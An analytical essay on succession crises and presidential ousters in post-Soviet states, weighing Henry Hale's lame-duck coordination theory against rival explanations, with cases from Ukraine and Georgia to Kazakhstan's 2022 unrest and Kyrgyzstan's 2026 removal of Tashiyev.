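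In December, a party the Kremlin had set up that autumn won 23% of the vote, compared with 13% for the governors' alliance. Yeltsin resigned on New Year's Eve, which made Putin acting president and brought the election forward to March. Primakov decided not to run, and Putin won in the first round with 53%.

Yeltsin and Kuchma were very unpopular lame ducks, and both had made their heir prime minister. Each faced a rival coalition that included people from his own side. Hale emphasises that Putin had become much more popular than any rival, while Yanukovych never did.

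But the two heirs also differed in how much they threatened other people. Yanukovych came with a powerful network, and others could easily imagine what it would take from them. Putin had been a KGB officer and an aide to the mayor of St Petersburg and had no industrial group or regional machine of his own, so most networks could hope to do business with him. Some were wrong, as Hale notes that Putin eventually turned against several of the networks that had helped him rise. In the coordination model, a loyal network stood to keep more under Putin than a rival of the Donetsk group did under Yanukovych. Two countries are too few to separate the effect of this difference from the effect of popularity.

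Leaders may also be popular partly because they hold power. Hale accepts this, but argues that Putin, Lukashenka and several other leaders became popular largely before they built their political machines and media monopolies. He is right that Putin had no media monopoly in 1999, since NTV still opposed him, but the two largest national channels, ORT and RTR, were already promoting him and attacking Primakov.

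It is also unclear how few supporters an heir must have to count as unpopular. Yanukovych still won 44% in the repeat run-off, so his support had not collapsed. If trailing a rival is enough, part of Hale's finding is just that the candidate with fewer supporters loses. The more interesting part is that votes decided the outcome even though the president had seemed able to arrange the result he wanted.

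### Georgia, Abkhazia and Kyrgyzstan

Most people in Georgia expected Shevardnadze to leave at the end of his term in 2005. His party, the Citizens' Union, was mainly a patronage machine, and it fell apart in 2001–02 when leading members such as Mikheil Saakashvili abandoned him. After a fraudulent parliamentary election in November 2003, Saakashvili led protesters into parliament while Shevardnadze was speaking (Hale 2014, *Revolutions and Other Presidential Ousters*). Shevardnadze resigned the next day.

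The police hardly resisted. According to Way, the interior minister later admitted that they had not been paid for three months and asked why they should have obeyed. The missing pay gave them a reason to stand aside that had nothing to do with 2005.

Abkhazia, which broke away from Georgia in the early 1990s and depends on Russia for protection, also had a succession contest in 2004–05. Its first president, Vladislav Ardzinba, was seriously ill and at the end of his last term. Putin backed Ardzinba's chosen successor, Raul Khajimba, but the opposition leader, Sergei Bagapsh, won the vote. After weeks of confrontation, the two men agreed to run together in a new election, with Bagapsh as the candidate for president. The case is useful because Western money and advice can't explain Khajimba's defeat, which came despite Russia's support.

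In Kyrgyzstan, Akayev was due to leave office in October 2005. His opponents accused him of rigging the parliamentary elections in February and March of that year. In some regions, a few hundred protesters were enough to seize the government, and Akayev fled the country on 24 March during a rally of about ten thousand people in the capital. The winners in Georgia, Ukraine and Kyrgyzstan had nearly all served the presidents they removed. Kurmanbek Bakiyev, who succeeded Akayev, had been his prime minister.

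### How constitutions affect the return to one pyramid

Saakashvili and Bakiyev both won their first presidential elections with around 90% of the vote or more. In *After Revolution*, Hale (2014) finds such quick consolidation unsurprising and attributes it to the presidency's information and focal effects. Even a new president who is only first among equals in a revolutionary coalition gains an advantage over partners by holding the office.

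Ukraine at first divided power between its president and prime minister, while Georgia kept a dominant presidency and moved back towards autocracy. In return for the repeat run-off, Yushchenko accepted a constitutional change that let parliament choose the prime minister from 2006. Some networks gathered around Yushchenko and others around Tymoshenko, who twice became prime minister. A PONARS Eurasia memo describes the result as two competing centres of power. Freedom House rated Ukraine "Free" between 2005 and 2010, a rating no other post-Soviet country outside the Baltic had ever received.

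Ukraine's later constitutional changes provide a further test because they allow a comparison within one country. Yanukovych won the presidency in 2010, the Constitutional Court restored the old presidential constitution that autumn, and politics then became more closed. After he fell in February 2014, parliament brought back the divided-executive constitution. Ukraine again had several competing networks, even though Poroshenko won the presidency in a single round with 54.7% of the vote.

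The timing in 2010 weakens this evidence, however. Yanukovych used his popularity after the election to persuade parliament to install his ally as prime minister, and only then got the old constitution back. So the divided constitution had not stopped the networks from gathering around him, and their support was part of the reason it was replaced.

The same objection is weaker for Georgia. Saakashvili was still the dominant figure when he shifted power from the presidency to the prime minister, either to limit his successor or to become prime minister himself, so strong rivals did not force the change on him. Georgia became more open for several years after he left, but the ruling party, Georgian Dream, has since concentrated power again under a parliamentary constitution.

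Moldova's Communists had already managed this in the 2000s, when they were popular enough to take all the main posts in a parliamentary system. Hale acknowledges that such constitutions "can sometimes be overpowered". They seem to delay the return to a single pyramid when several networks are similarly strong, but to delay it much less when one party or leader is far ahead.

### Could anyone have seen the lame duck beforehand?

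Hale's central result has a circularity problem that more cases can't fix. If elites' expectations make a president a lame duck, and a crisis changes those expectations, then every president who falls counts as a lame duck the day before. The claim is informative only when evidence that elites expected the president to leave predates the crisis.

Way, who disagrees with Hale about the main causes of the 2003–05 ousters, also reports that people expected Shevardnadze to leave in 2005. He adds that observers had known since 2002 that Yushchenko would be a serious threat to Kuchma's successor.

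Two later ousters are harder to explain by lame-duck status. Bakiyev won re-election in Kyrgyzstan in July 2009, to a term that ran until 2014. He gave his son Maxim control of a new agency with a large role in the economy, which alarmed other networks. In April 2010, after sharp increases in heating and electricity prices, crowds attacked government buildings in the capital. Security forces killed more than 80 people, and Bakiyev fled. He could be called a lame duck only because he was in his last permitted term, which is true of almost every second-term president from the day that term begins.

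In Ukraine, Yanukovych was in his first term in 2014 and could have run again in 2015. Protests began in November 2013 when he refused to sign an agreement with the European Union, and grew after police beat demonstrators. He had also angered several oligarchs by letting his son's circle expand at their expense. Between 18 and 20 February 2014, about a hundred people died in Kyiv, most of them protesters.

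By the evening of 20 February, enough of Yanukovych's deputies had deserted him that parliament was able to pass an order sending the security forces back to barracks. The next day he signed a deal for early elections by December, which made him a lame duck. He left Kyiv that night, and parliament removed him on 22 February with no votes against. The deal may well have hastened the collapse, but the desertions had begun before it.

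Hale attributes Yanukovych's fall to his deep unpopularity, brutality, impatience and ineptitude. Hale's 2016 article lists "major missteps by leaders" alongside succession crises as things that can break up a pyramid. This theory is reasonable, but looser than one in which only lame-duck presidents are ousted.

A stricter coding calls a president a lame duck only if a term limit, illness or announced retirement put his exit in view before the crisis and within about two years. The main cases then look like this:

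| Case | Exit in view beforehand | Support for president or heir | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia 1996 | No | Very low, then recovered | Survived |
| Armenia 1996 | No | Low | Survived |
| Armenia 1998 | No | Low | Fell |
| Russia 1999–2000 | Yes | High for the heir | Survived |
| Ukraine 2000–01 | No | Low | Survived |
| Georgia 2003 | Yes | Low | Fell |
| Ukraine 2004 | Yes | Heir behind his rival | Fell |
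| Abkhazia 2004–05 | Yes | Heir behind his rival | Fell |
| Kyrgyzstan 2005 | Yes | Low | Fell |
| Armenia 2008 | Yes | Unclear | Survived |
| Kyrgyzstan 2010 | No | Low | Fell |
| Ukraine 2014 | No | Low | Fell |

Armenian President Levon Ter-Petrossian resigned in 1998 under pressure from his own ministers, who rejected his proposed compromise over Nagorno-Karabakh. His term ran to 2001, and Hale treats this as an elite contest that began outside an election period.

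All four clearly unpopular sides fell when the president's exit was in view, while three of the six unpopular sides survived when it wasn't. These numbers are tiny. The list also misses unpopular presidents who survived without a memorable crisis, so the survival rate without an exit in view is probably higher than half. An approaching exit therefore seems to make an unpopular president much easier to remove, but it doesn't seem to be required, which agrees with the coordination model.

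### Weak states, imitation and private wealth

Way thinks the important differences are in the regimes themselves. Autocrats in countries with weak ties to the West tend to survive if they have at least one of three things: a ruling party held together by more than patronage, security forces that have won a major conflict, or control over most of the country's wealth. Georgia, Ukraine and Kyrgyzstan had none of these.

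The contrast between Georgia and Armenia supports Way's argument. In 1996, between 100,000 and 200,000 Armenians protested against a rigged presidential election. Armenia had recently won the war over Nagorno-Karabakh, and its army, police and war veterans sealed off the capital and arrested 250 opposition leaders. In Georgia, Shevardnadze faced far smaller crowds, but his state had lost two wars against separatists and could not pay its police.

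Armenia in 2008 is especially hard for Hale's theory to explain. A term limit was forcing President Robert Kocharian out, many high officials defected, and crowds protested against a fraudulent count in favour of his heir, Serzh Sargsyan. The security forces opened fire, and Sargsyan took office. Hale's theory can explain this if Sargsyan was popular enough, but the fraud makes it hard to know whether he was. Way's explanation, that the soldiers were willing to shoot, doesn't depend on Sargsyan's popularity.

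Way's factors explain timing less well, because they change slowly. Ukraine's security services and ruling coalition were about as strong in 2001 as in 2004. In *Debating the Color Revolutions: Getting Real About "Real Causes"*, Valerie Bunce and Sharon Wolchik (2009) similarly object that very weak regimes can last for years. They attribute the defeats to united oppositions that registered voters, got them to the polls and monitored the count.

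The two theories overlap in practice. Way writes that allies held together only by short-term patronage left once the leader "began to look weak", which is close to what Hale means by a change in expectations. Such a change would then be most dangerous to presidents who lack the strengths on Way's list, since a president with a disciplined party or a loyal army can still rely on it when the networks begin to doubt him.

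Imitation across borders is another possible cause. Activists from Serbia, where protesters had removed Slobodan Milošević in 2000, trained others in Georgia and Ukraine, and the movements copied each other's methods. Mark Beissinger, in *Debating the Color Revolutions*, argues that weak regimes alone can't explain why the revolutions took such similar forms or why attempts multiplied so quickly. Bunce and Wolchik also emphasise cooperation between local activists and foreign supporters of democracy.

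Way replies that the revolutions followed each country's own electoral calendar, just as several cars may pull into a petrol station because each needs fuel, without any driver copying another. In Belarus in 2006, the opposition united behind one candidate, stayed peaceful and put up tents as the Ukrainians had, but Lukashenka was never in danger. Charles Fairbanks (2009), in *Debating the Color Revolutions: Necessary Distinctions*, finds Way's point about timing and electoral cycles compelling but criticises other parts of his argument.

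Term schedules also explain some of the clustering. Kuchma and Ardzinba first took office as president in 1994, and Shevardnadze and Akayev won elections under new constitutions in 1995. With two terms of five years each, all four reached their limits in 2004–05. Because the end of the Soviet Union had put them on similar schedules, the ousters would have come close together even without imitation. Imitation better explains the tents, colours and youth movements than who won.

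Electoral fraud may have brought ordinary people out to protest. Joshua Tucker, in *Enough! Electoral Fraud, Collective Action Problems, and Post-Communist Colored Revolutions*, argues that citizens usually see little point in risking a challenge to the regime, but that a stolen election can change that calculation for all of them at once. His account of protest is persuasive, but fraud was also common in Armenia, Azerbaijan and Belarus, where the governments survived, so it can't by itself explain which presidents fell.

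In *The Color of Money*, Scott Radnitz argues that privatisation created a class of business owners whose interests sometimes conflicted with the regime's. After fraudulent elections, these owners paid for protests and helped show how widespread the discontent was. Where the state kept most of the economy, as in Belarus, the opposition had few people to ask for money.

This describes Ukraine very well, but most of the owners rich enough to finance a revolution in 2004 had supported Kuchma in 1999. Private wealth made it possible for them to defect, but it does not explain why they did so in 2004. Russia and Kazakhstan also privatised a great deal but had no successful revolution. Barbara Junisbai (2012), in *Improbable but Potentially Pivotal Oppositions*, tested the supposed link between privatisation and political pluralism with data from across the region, and found that the relationship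 differed fundamentally from the standard account.

Hale (2014), in *Explaining Post-Soviet Regime Dynamics*, concludes that foreign influence, imitation, leaders' personal qualities, patterns of ownership, social media and the strength of the state each explain little of the variation within the post-Soviet region, though some may matter more elsewhere. Several of his replies to these explanations are good. If oil and gas keep autocrats in power, the regimes in Belarus and Tajikistan should be less durable than those in Russia and Kazakhstan. If autocrats survive because they learn from one another's mistakes, that still doesn't explain why only some of them learn, or why their opponents don't learn as well. Hale also notes that Russia has failed to keep unpopular clients in power even in tiny South Ossetia.

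The reply is least convincing about the state's ability to use force. In Hale's theory, soldiers obey because they expect the president to last. Armenia's veterans may have obeyed for that reason, but they had also fought together and were close to the men giving the orders.

Another difficulty is that Hale's theory assumes elites put safety and reward ahead of belief. In *Post-Imperial Democracies* (2010), the political scientist Stephen Hanson argues that clear ideologies can hold a party together through uncertain times, because committed members care about a distant future and will accept losses now. Such members wouldn't leave a leader just because he was about to lose power, and they might join a challenger who seemed certain to fail. If Hanson is right, Hale's theory holds only where such commitments are weak.

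Political convictions were weak in most post-Soviet elites, but perhaps not in all. Ukraine's 2004 vote split sharply, with the west and centre on one side and the south and east on the other, and the political scientist Dominique Arel has argued that national identity was the main reason. Some of the western Ukrainian elites who left Kuchma's side may have done so partly because they, or their voters, believed in what Yushchenko stood for, but their behaviour alone can't show whether conviction played a part.

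### Armenia, Belarus and Kyrgyzstan after the book

In 2008 Way singled out Armenia and Belarus as particularly vulnerable to defections because neither had a strong ruling party. Both later faced the largest protests in their recent history. Hale's book came out before those protests, so he could not have fitted the theory to them.

Armenia's Serzh Sargsyan reached his two-term limit in April 2018. He had prepared by moving power from the presidency to the prime minister, and parliament elected him prime minister on 17 April. He was no longer formally a lame duck, and his party had a majority. But Nikol Pashinyan, an opposition deputy whose alliance held 9 of the 105 seats, had been leading a protest march towards the capital. The crowds grew every day, some soldiers joined them in uniform, and Sargsyan resigned on 23 April. Two days later, a coalition partner ended its alliance with his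 party. On 8 May parliament elected Pashinyan prime minister with the help of about a dozen deputies from Sargsyan's party.

This is hard to reconcile with the rule that leaders are ousted only when they are lame ducks. Sargsyan was unpopular but had arranged to stay, and most of the visible defections came after he resigned. The old term limit may still have mattered, by giving everyone who wanted him gone the same date to act. Armenians had known for more than two years that in April 2018 he would either leave office or break his earlier promise not to become prime minister.

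Belarus fits Hale's rule better. Lukashenka claimed 80% of the vote in the August 2020 presidential election, a result few people believed. Hundreds of thousands protested, and some diplomats, state television staff and police officers resigned. But Lukashenka had no term limit and no heir, and he showed no sign of leaving. Senior officials and security chiefs stayed with him, the police detained thousands of people, and he remained in power.

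Other theories also fit this outcome. The state controlled most jobs in Belarus, as Way had emphasised, and Russia offered loans and a reserve police force. It's hard to say how much of the elites' loyalty came from Lukashenka's own prospects and how much from Putin's visible support, which improved those prospects.

Kyrgyzstan was different because its constitution had divided power since 2010 and limited presidents to a single six-year term. In October 2020, parties close to President Sooronbay Jeenbekov won most of the seats in a parliamentary election, and many people thought vote buying had decided the result. Protesters stormed the government headquarters and freed several politicians from prison, including Sadyr Japarov, who became prime minister within days. Jeenbekov resigned on 15 October, halfway through his term.

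Whether Jeenbekov counts as a lame duck depends on the definition. He could never run again, so in one sense he had been a lame duck since he took office in 2017. But he had three years left when he fell, about as long as Kuchma had when he survived the protests of 2001. Labeling only one of them a lame duck after the outcomes are known doesn't explain why one fell and the other survived.

Later events fit Hale's account of regrouping better. Japarov won the presidency in January 2021 with 79% of the vote. On the same day, voters chose to return to a presidential system, and a new constitution that spring gave him most of the powers the 2010 revolution had taken from the office.

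## How leaders try to avoid becoming lame ducks

In June 2020 Vladimir Putin gave an unusually frank reason for changing Russia's constitution, which barred him from running again when his term ended in 2024. He told the state television channel Rossiya that unless Russians approved amendments resetting the count of his terms, many parts of the government would within about two years stop their normal work to search for a possible successor. "We must be working, not looking for successors," he said, in the translation Reuters used. He added that he knew this from personal experience.

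How presidents handle succession is worth taking seriously as evidence about the lame-duck problem. Their security services give them reports, which no researcher can see, on what governors and ministers say in private. Putin had also experienced the problem himself, as the heir in 1999 and as the incumbent in 2007, when officials spent months trying to guess whom he would choose.

But it is evidence of what presidents fear, and their fears may be wrong. Putin was also campaigning. The main days of voting on the amendments began that same week, and he needed a more acceptable reason for extending his rule than wanting to stay in power. His stated reason is a little more believable because it was slightly embarrassing, since it implied that his own officials would stop being loyal before his term ended.

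The measures themselves are harder to interpret. If a president abolishes a term limit and nobody defects, the change may have prevented defections, or there may never have been any to prevent. Presidents may also abolish a limit because they want to stay for the money, to avoid prosecution, or because they think nobody else can do the job. Hiding an heir's name until the last moment, or sacking the ally who seemed likely to take over, is better evidence that a president fears being abandoned early, because a president without that fear would have less reason to do either.

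### Removing the limit

Putin began his reform on 15 January 2020 by proposing to limit every president to two terms in total. The existing rule only banned more than two terms in a row. He also proposed writing the State Council, an advisory body that includes the regional governors, into the constitution. Prime Minister Dmitry Medvedev's government resigned the same day. Many observers guessed that Putin meant to leave the presidency in 2024 and run the country from the State Council.

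The guessing ended after less than two months, on 10 March, when Valentina Tereshkova, a member of parliament and former cosmonaut, proposed the reset and Putin went to parliament to accept it. The reset allowed him two more six-year terms, until 2036. He had already ruled out a State Council with presidential powers because it would create dual power in the state, according to *"Everlasting Putin" and the reform of the Russian Constitution* (2020) by OSW, a research institute in Warsaw. OSW reported growing concern among the Russian elite about the "2024 question", although 2024 was still four years away and Putin's approval rating was above 60%.

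The reset did not commit Putin to running again. The Moscow Times' *‘We’ll See’: Putin Says He’s Open to Seeking Fifth Term* (2020) reported that he said in the June interview that he hadn't decided. In the coordination model, he didn't need to decide, as long as a governor thinking about defecting in 2022 believed that he might still be president in 2025. That belief kept the punishment k high, and 2024 was no longer a date by which everyone would have to choose a side.

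Another of the amendments affected k more directly by requiring ministers, members of parliament, judges and prosecutors to give up foreign citizenship and residence rights and keep their financial assets in Russia. A Russian president can't easily seize a bank account in Zurich, so an official who has one loses less by being disloyal. OSW notes that the Kremlin also considered banning foreign real estate but dropped the idea because it would have affected too many members of the elite.

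Officially, 78% of voters approved the amendments. Putin ran in 2024 and won, and no public contest to succeed him broke out in the years between. When the mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin marched part of his army towards Moscow in June 2023, no governor or minister joined him. This fits Putin's argument, but elites might have stayed in line without the reset, because Russia had been at war since February 2022 and the state was jailing people for much smaller acts of disloyalty than joining Prigozhin.

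The long survival of presidents who remove their term limits is weak evidence that removing the limits helps leaders stay in power. Presidents who succeed in doing so tend to be strong already, and would probably have been hard to remove anyway. Kuchma, by contrast, was too unpopular to use the court ruling that let him run again.

### Keeping the successor uncertain

Putin could have changed the constitution in 2007, when he was healthy and at the height of his popularity. Instead he made it known that he would leave the presidency in 2008, but did not name a successor. He had made Medvedev and the former defence minister Sergei Ivanov first deputy prime ministers, and state television promoted both. In September 2007 he added to the uncertainty by appointing Viktor Zubkov, a little-known official, as prime minister.

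Polls showed that large shares of the electorate would vote for whomever Putin endorsed. In Hale's reading, this gave the networks little reason to organize protests or campaign for more democracy, so they fought over whom he would endorse. Networks with roots in rival security services arrested each other's people and leaked damaging material to newspapers. In October, for example, officers of the FSB, the main domestic security service, arrested a general from the federal drug control agency. The agency's head, Viktor Cherkesov, then warned in a national newspaper about infighting among the services.

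An uncertain succession protects a president because networks that want to abandon him early don't know whom to join. Anyone who backed Ivanov in the summer of 2007 would have chosen the wrong man. As long as Putin's endorsement was valuable and he had not yet given it, every network needed his goodwill, and his approaching departure may even have made them more attentive to him.

The weakness of delaying the choice of a successor was that Putin eventually had to name one. He endorsed Medvedev on 10 December 2007, and the next day Medvedev said he would make Putin prime minister. Putin also became leader of the ruling party, United Russia. With both posts, he remained someone officials could not safely ignore after he gave up the presidency.

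The infighting of 2007 supports Hale's view that an expected departure divides networks even when a president is very popular. This evidence is not conclusive, because Russia's security services had already been fighting over smuggling cases and business interests for years. A historian would have to show that the conflict worsened as his departure approached, but much of the relevant material is secret.

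For the next four years, nobody could be sure whether Putin or Medvedev mattered more. Hale connects this uncertainty with a noticeable opening of politics, which some Russians called a "thaw". The thaw was limited, since Medvedev also replaced several of the most powerful governors and lengthened future presidential terms from four years to six, and fewer parties could get on the ballot.

On 24 September 2011 Putin and Medvedev announced that they would swap the posts of president and prime minister. Both had lost popularity after the financial crisis of 2008–09. In the December parliamentary election, officials used crude fraud and pressure to raise United Russia's vote, and tens of thousands of people protested in Moscow. The government at first made concessions, allowing opposition figures back on television, putting cameras in nearly all polling stations, making it easier to register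 parties and bringing back some form of direct elections for governors. After Putin won in March 2012, it became harsher again and put growing pressure on people who had moved towards the opposition, such as the billionaire Mikhail Prokhorov, to show loyalty.

Hale treats 2011–12 as another opening caused by a succession, combined with weaker popularity. The timing fits only partly, because the exchange of offices had removed most of the doubt about who would be the next president more than two months before the big protests. Anger at the fraud, and at two men settling the presidency between themselves, explains the crowds better than elite uncertainty does. Most elites did not switch sides. Finance minister Alexei Kudrin lost his job after publicly refusing to serve under Medvedev, and later spoke at a protest, but he did not break with Putin. This is roughly how elites should behave if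 they expect the same patron to be back in the Kremlin within months.

### Leaving the presidency and keeping other offices

Nursultan Nazarbayev had led Kazakhstan for almost thirty years when he resigned in March 2019, at 78. No term limit applied to him. Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, the speaker of the Senate, became acting president and won an election in June with about 71% of the vote. Tokayev was a career diplomat without a large business or regional network. Nazarbayev's eldest daughter, Dariga, replaced Tokayev as speaker, which put her next in line for the presidency.

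Nazarbayev was still chairman of the Security Council for life, head of the ruling party, and "Leader of the Nation" with legal immunity. From October 2019, Tokayev needed his agreement to appoint most ministers, the governors and the security chiefs. Nazarbayev's relatives and friends also still held large parts of the economy. Officials in 2019 therefore had good reason to keep pleasing him.

Nazarbayev's arrangement was meant to deal with two dangers. An old president who never names a successor leaves elites to prepare for a fight when he dies. One who names an heir and stays in office creates a rival, which is the crown-prince problem. Nazarbayev handed over the presidency, which is usually the focal point for elites, but tried to keep control of the rewards and punishments that make them care about it.

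Nazarbayev's hold on power began to weaken within about a year. Tokayev removed Dariga Nazarbayeva from the Senate in May 2020, and in November 2021 Nazarbayev announced that he would hand over the party too. On 2 January 2022, people in the western oil town of Zhanaozen protested against a sudden rise in the price of fuel gas. The protests spread across the country, and some crowds shouted "Old man, go away!" In Almaty, the largest city, armed men joined the unrest, and attackers burned the city hall and seized the airport.

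Tokayev took over the Security Council on 5 January and asked for help from a Russian-led military alliance, which sent about 2,500 troops. He told his own forces to shoot without warning. The official death toll was 238. Security officers arrested Karim Massimov, a former prime minister close to Nazarbayev who headed the main security service. In 2023, after a closed trial, a court sentenced him to 18 years in prison for treason.

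Tokayev called the violence an attempted coup. Many Kazakhs suspect that people around Nazarbayev organised part of it to keep their positions, but the government has published little that would let outsiders check this. The price rise and long-standing anger at inequality are enough to explain how the protests started. It is less clear why the police abandoned some buildings in Almaty. They may have obeyed a faction or simply run away.

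The aftermath is better documented. Within two weeks, Nazarbayev's sons-in-law had left their posts at the state oil-transport and gas companies and at the national business association. On 18 January Nazarbayev said in a video that he was a pensioner and that there was no conflict in the elite. No large network came to his defence. This fast collapse would make sense if his influence had rested on people's belief that he could still punish them. But Russia had just shown that it supported Tokayev, and frightened officials would have had reason to side with him in any case.

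Tokayev then limited his own time in office. A constitutional change in September 2022 allowed each president a single seven-year term, and that November he won a term ending in 2029, so Kazakhstan's elites knew when he was due to leave. In March 2026 voters approved a new constitution, and Tokayev asked the Constitutional Court whether people who had held high office under the old one could do so again. *Kazakhstan Court Ruling Clears Legal Path for Tokayev to Seek Another Term* (Matveev 2026) reports that the court ruled on 7 July that they could. The single seven-year term remains, but Tokayev's current term doesn't count towards it.

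Tokayev has not said that he will run, and he has named 2029 as the date of the next election. According to Matveev, the political analyst Marat Shibutov connected the ruling with expectations of an imminent transfer of power, which can set off early competition within the elite. Shibutov helped draft the constitution, so his view is partly an insider's defense of it. But it closely resembles what Putin said in 2020, and it came three years before the end of Tokayev's term. Both presidents got the legal right to stay before saying whether they would use it. That would make sense if the right itself keeps officials loyal, but a president who had already decided to run and didn't want to admit it would do the same.

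### Removing the expected successor

After 2020, Sadyr Japarov ran Kyrgyzstan with an old friend, Kamchybek Tashiyev, who headed the state security service (GKNB). Tashiyev had his own following in the security agencies and in the south. By early 2026, many people could imagine him as the next president.

How long Japarov could stay in office was open to dispute. He had won the presidency in January 2021 under the old limit of a single six-year term, but the constitution adopted that spring allowed two five-year terms. On 9 February 2026, 75 public figures, including former senior officials, published a letter calling for an early presidential election, which they said would clear up the question. According to Pannier (2026), in *Kyrgyz Court Convicts Former Security Chief Tashiyev, Parliamentary Speaker, and Six Others*, Japarov and others saw the letter as an attempt to push him out.

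Police began detaining some of the letter's authors within hours. The next day Japarov sacked Tashiyev, who was in Germany for a medical examination. Over the following days several ministers and senior GKNB officers lost their jobs, as did the heads of Osh and Manas, the second and third largest cities. Japarov put the GKNB under his own control and took the border service away from it. The speaker of parliament, Nurlanbek Turgunbek uulu, resigned when he got back from Turkey. That same month the Constitutional Court ruled that Japarov's six-year term counted as his first under the new constitution, so he could run again.

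At the time, Japarov said only that he had acted to "prevent a split in society". *Japarov Breaks the Kyrgyz Tandem* (Cutler, 2026) reported that he had pointed to members of parliament dividing into "pro-president" and "pro-general" camps. Cutler thinks that the possibility of an early election forced everyone in Kyrgyz politics to reconsider their loyalties, and that politicians there change sides in anticipation because prosecutors may go after those who picked the wrong camp.

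Six months later, Japarov gave a different account. In an interview released on 13 August, he said that he had planned to leave office in 2027 and support Tashiyev as his successor. *Japarov Says Tashiyev Was His Planned Successor as Prosecutors Seek Nine-Year Terms* (Bland, 2026) quotes him as saying: "Kamchy would become president, and I would retire." He said he had told Tashiyev of the plan roughly a year earlier and urged him to impose more discipline on the people around him. He then decided that Tashiyev was not ready, citing the behaviour of some of Tashiyev's associates, the letter, and the two camps in parliament.

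If this is accurate, it closely fits the crown-prince problem, in which a president picks an heir, politicians start gathering around the heir while the president is still in office, and the president gets rid of him. But Japarov had strong reasons to present himself as a generous friend whom Tashiyev had let down, and he was speaking while prosecutors were seeking a nine-year prison sentence for Tashiyev. His spokesman had also said in 2024 that Japarov planned to run again. The camps in parliament are the best-supported part of the story because reports of them date from February, but those reports also relied heavily on Japarov.

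Naming an heir may not have caused the trouble, either. Japarov described a private conversation, and nothing he said suggests that members of parliament knew about it. They may have gathered around Tashiyev because he was the country's second most powerful man and commanded armed officers, which could worry a president at any time. The succession explains the timing better than the rivalry, since the letter appeared less than a year before Japarov's term was due to end and raised the question of whether he could stay in office.

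Prosecutors charged Tashiyev in the spring, but police never took him into custody. On 2 July a court in Bishkek, the capital, convicted him, the former speaker and six others of plotting to overthrow the government violently. It sentenced each to four years in prison but replaced this with three years of probation. On 10 September an appeal court changed the offence to interfering with voting rights, cut the probation to two years and lifted an order to confiscate their property. Pannier (2026) reports in *Kyrgyz Court Upholds Ex-Security Chief Tashiyev’s Conviction but Changes Charge* that Tashiyev's lawyer complained that the defence had never had a chance to answer the new charge.

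The sentences are mild for an alleged coup. Japarov may not have needed harsher ones. A person on probation can still be sent to prison, and the other officials who had been close to Tashiyev could see that disloyalty would be punished, but not so severely that they had to fight to survive. Another possible reason is that the evidence for a plot was weak.

Other opponents fared worse than this. In October a court sentenced the opposition leader Temirlan Sultanbekov to seven years in prison and Kadyr Atambayev, a former president's son, to four, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kyrgyzstan Court Jails Kadyr Atambayev and Temirlan Sultanbekov* (2026). Japarov filed to run on 10 November. Political analysts saw no serious threat to him among the other candidates, according to a Reuters report published by The Straits Times as *Kyrgyz strongman Japarov bids for second term as president*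 (2026).

Kyrgyzstan will hold its presidential election on 27 January 2027. By mid-November eleven people had applied to run. Tashiyev was not among them, although Japarov said in August that he had been willing to let Tashiyev compete. Applicants have until 8 December to collect 30,000 signatures, and Japarov had already collected the maximum of 60,000 (Yermasheva 2026, *Kyrgyzstan Presidential Election Draws Eleven Applicants, Including Japarov*). The electoral commission must finish registering candidates by 23 December. If Japarov wins, he will enter the last term the constitution allows him without Tashiyev, the partner who had been his most likely successor. Officials will then have five years to work out who will succeed him, unless he changes the rules again.

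### When elites agree quickly

Some successions in these countries happen without a struggle. Turkmenistan's first president, Saparmurat Niyazov, died in December 2006 without naming an heir. Under the constitution, the speaker of parliament, Ovezgeldy Atayev, should have become acting president, but the authorities stripped him of immunity and arrested him. Gurbanguly Berdimuhamedov, a deputy prime minister and the health minister, became acting president and chaired the funeral commission. Officials then changed the constitution so that an acting president could run in the election, and Berdimuhamedov won it in February 2007 with 89% of the vote.

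*The Tradition of Power* (The Times of Central Asia, 2026) points out that chairing a dead leader's funeral had been a sign of who would come next since the last years of the Soviet Union. This happened in Uzbekistan in 2016. Prime Minister Shavkat Mirziyoyev headed the commission for Islam Karimov's funeral, the chairman of the Senate declined the acting presidency that the constitution gave him, and parliament appointed Mirziyoyev instead. Chairing the commission gives no legal claim to power, but it is a focal point because everybody can see who was chosen to do it.

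In both countries, a handful of senior officials had probably chosen the successor before the public heard about the funeral arrangements, so the commission may have done more to announce the decision than to make it. Still, hundreds of lesser officials learned from it whom to obey.

The differences between these cases and the ones where elites split fit Hale's theory. A president who dies suddenly is never a lame duck for long, so rival networks don't have months to build coalitions or a contested election in which to test their strength. But Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan were also among the most repressive states in the world, with few independent business owners and no free media. Their elites might have agreed just as fast if the president had announced his retirement two years ahead. Both cases combined sudden death with severe repression, so they can't be used to separate the effects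 of the two.

Azerbaijan is a more useful comparison, because its president's health was visibly failing for months and it had opposition parties that could campaign. Heydar Aliyev, a former KGB general who had run the republic in Soviet times and again since 1993, collapsed twice during a speech on live television in April 2003.

Preparations had begun by August 2002, when a referendum changed the constitution so that the prime minister, not the speaker of parliament, would take over from a president who could not serve. In August 2003, with Heydar Aliyev in hospital abroad, parliament made his son Ilham prime minister. Ilham had been a senior executive of the state oil company and held a high post in the ruling party. Father and son both registered as candidates for the October election, which let the family put off the final choice, and Heydar withdrew two weeks before the vote. Official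 results gave Ilham 77%. Observers reported serious fraud. Police broke up the protests that followed and arrested hundreds of people. Heydar died in December.

The ruling networks stayed together, although the president was dying and the opposition was active. As an heir, a son has less reason than an ambitious minister to hurry his father out of office, and the father has less reason to fear him. He also inherits his father's friends and obligations. The health minister or the head of the presidential staff could expect a son to keep them on, since their positions were part of the arrangement that had made the family powerful. And none of these officials had to accept another as president.

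Many fathers, however, have no son whom the elite would accept. Karimov's elder daughter Gulnara had been a possible successor in Uzbekistan, but the authorities put her under house arrest while he was still alive, and she later went to prison. But Turkmenistan's Berdimuhamedov promoted his son Serdar through a series of high offices and handed him the presidency in 2022, while staying on as chairman of the People's Council. He may have learned from Nazarbayev's experience to guard that position carefully.

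### Why a successor's promises are hard to believe

All of these arrangements depend on what the next president does after taking office. Before the succession, a candidate needs money, television and votes, and will promise a great deal to get them. Once in office, he controls the police, the prosecutors and the courts, and his backers need him more than he needs them. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. His backers know that even if he is sincere, no court can hold him to his promises later.

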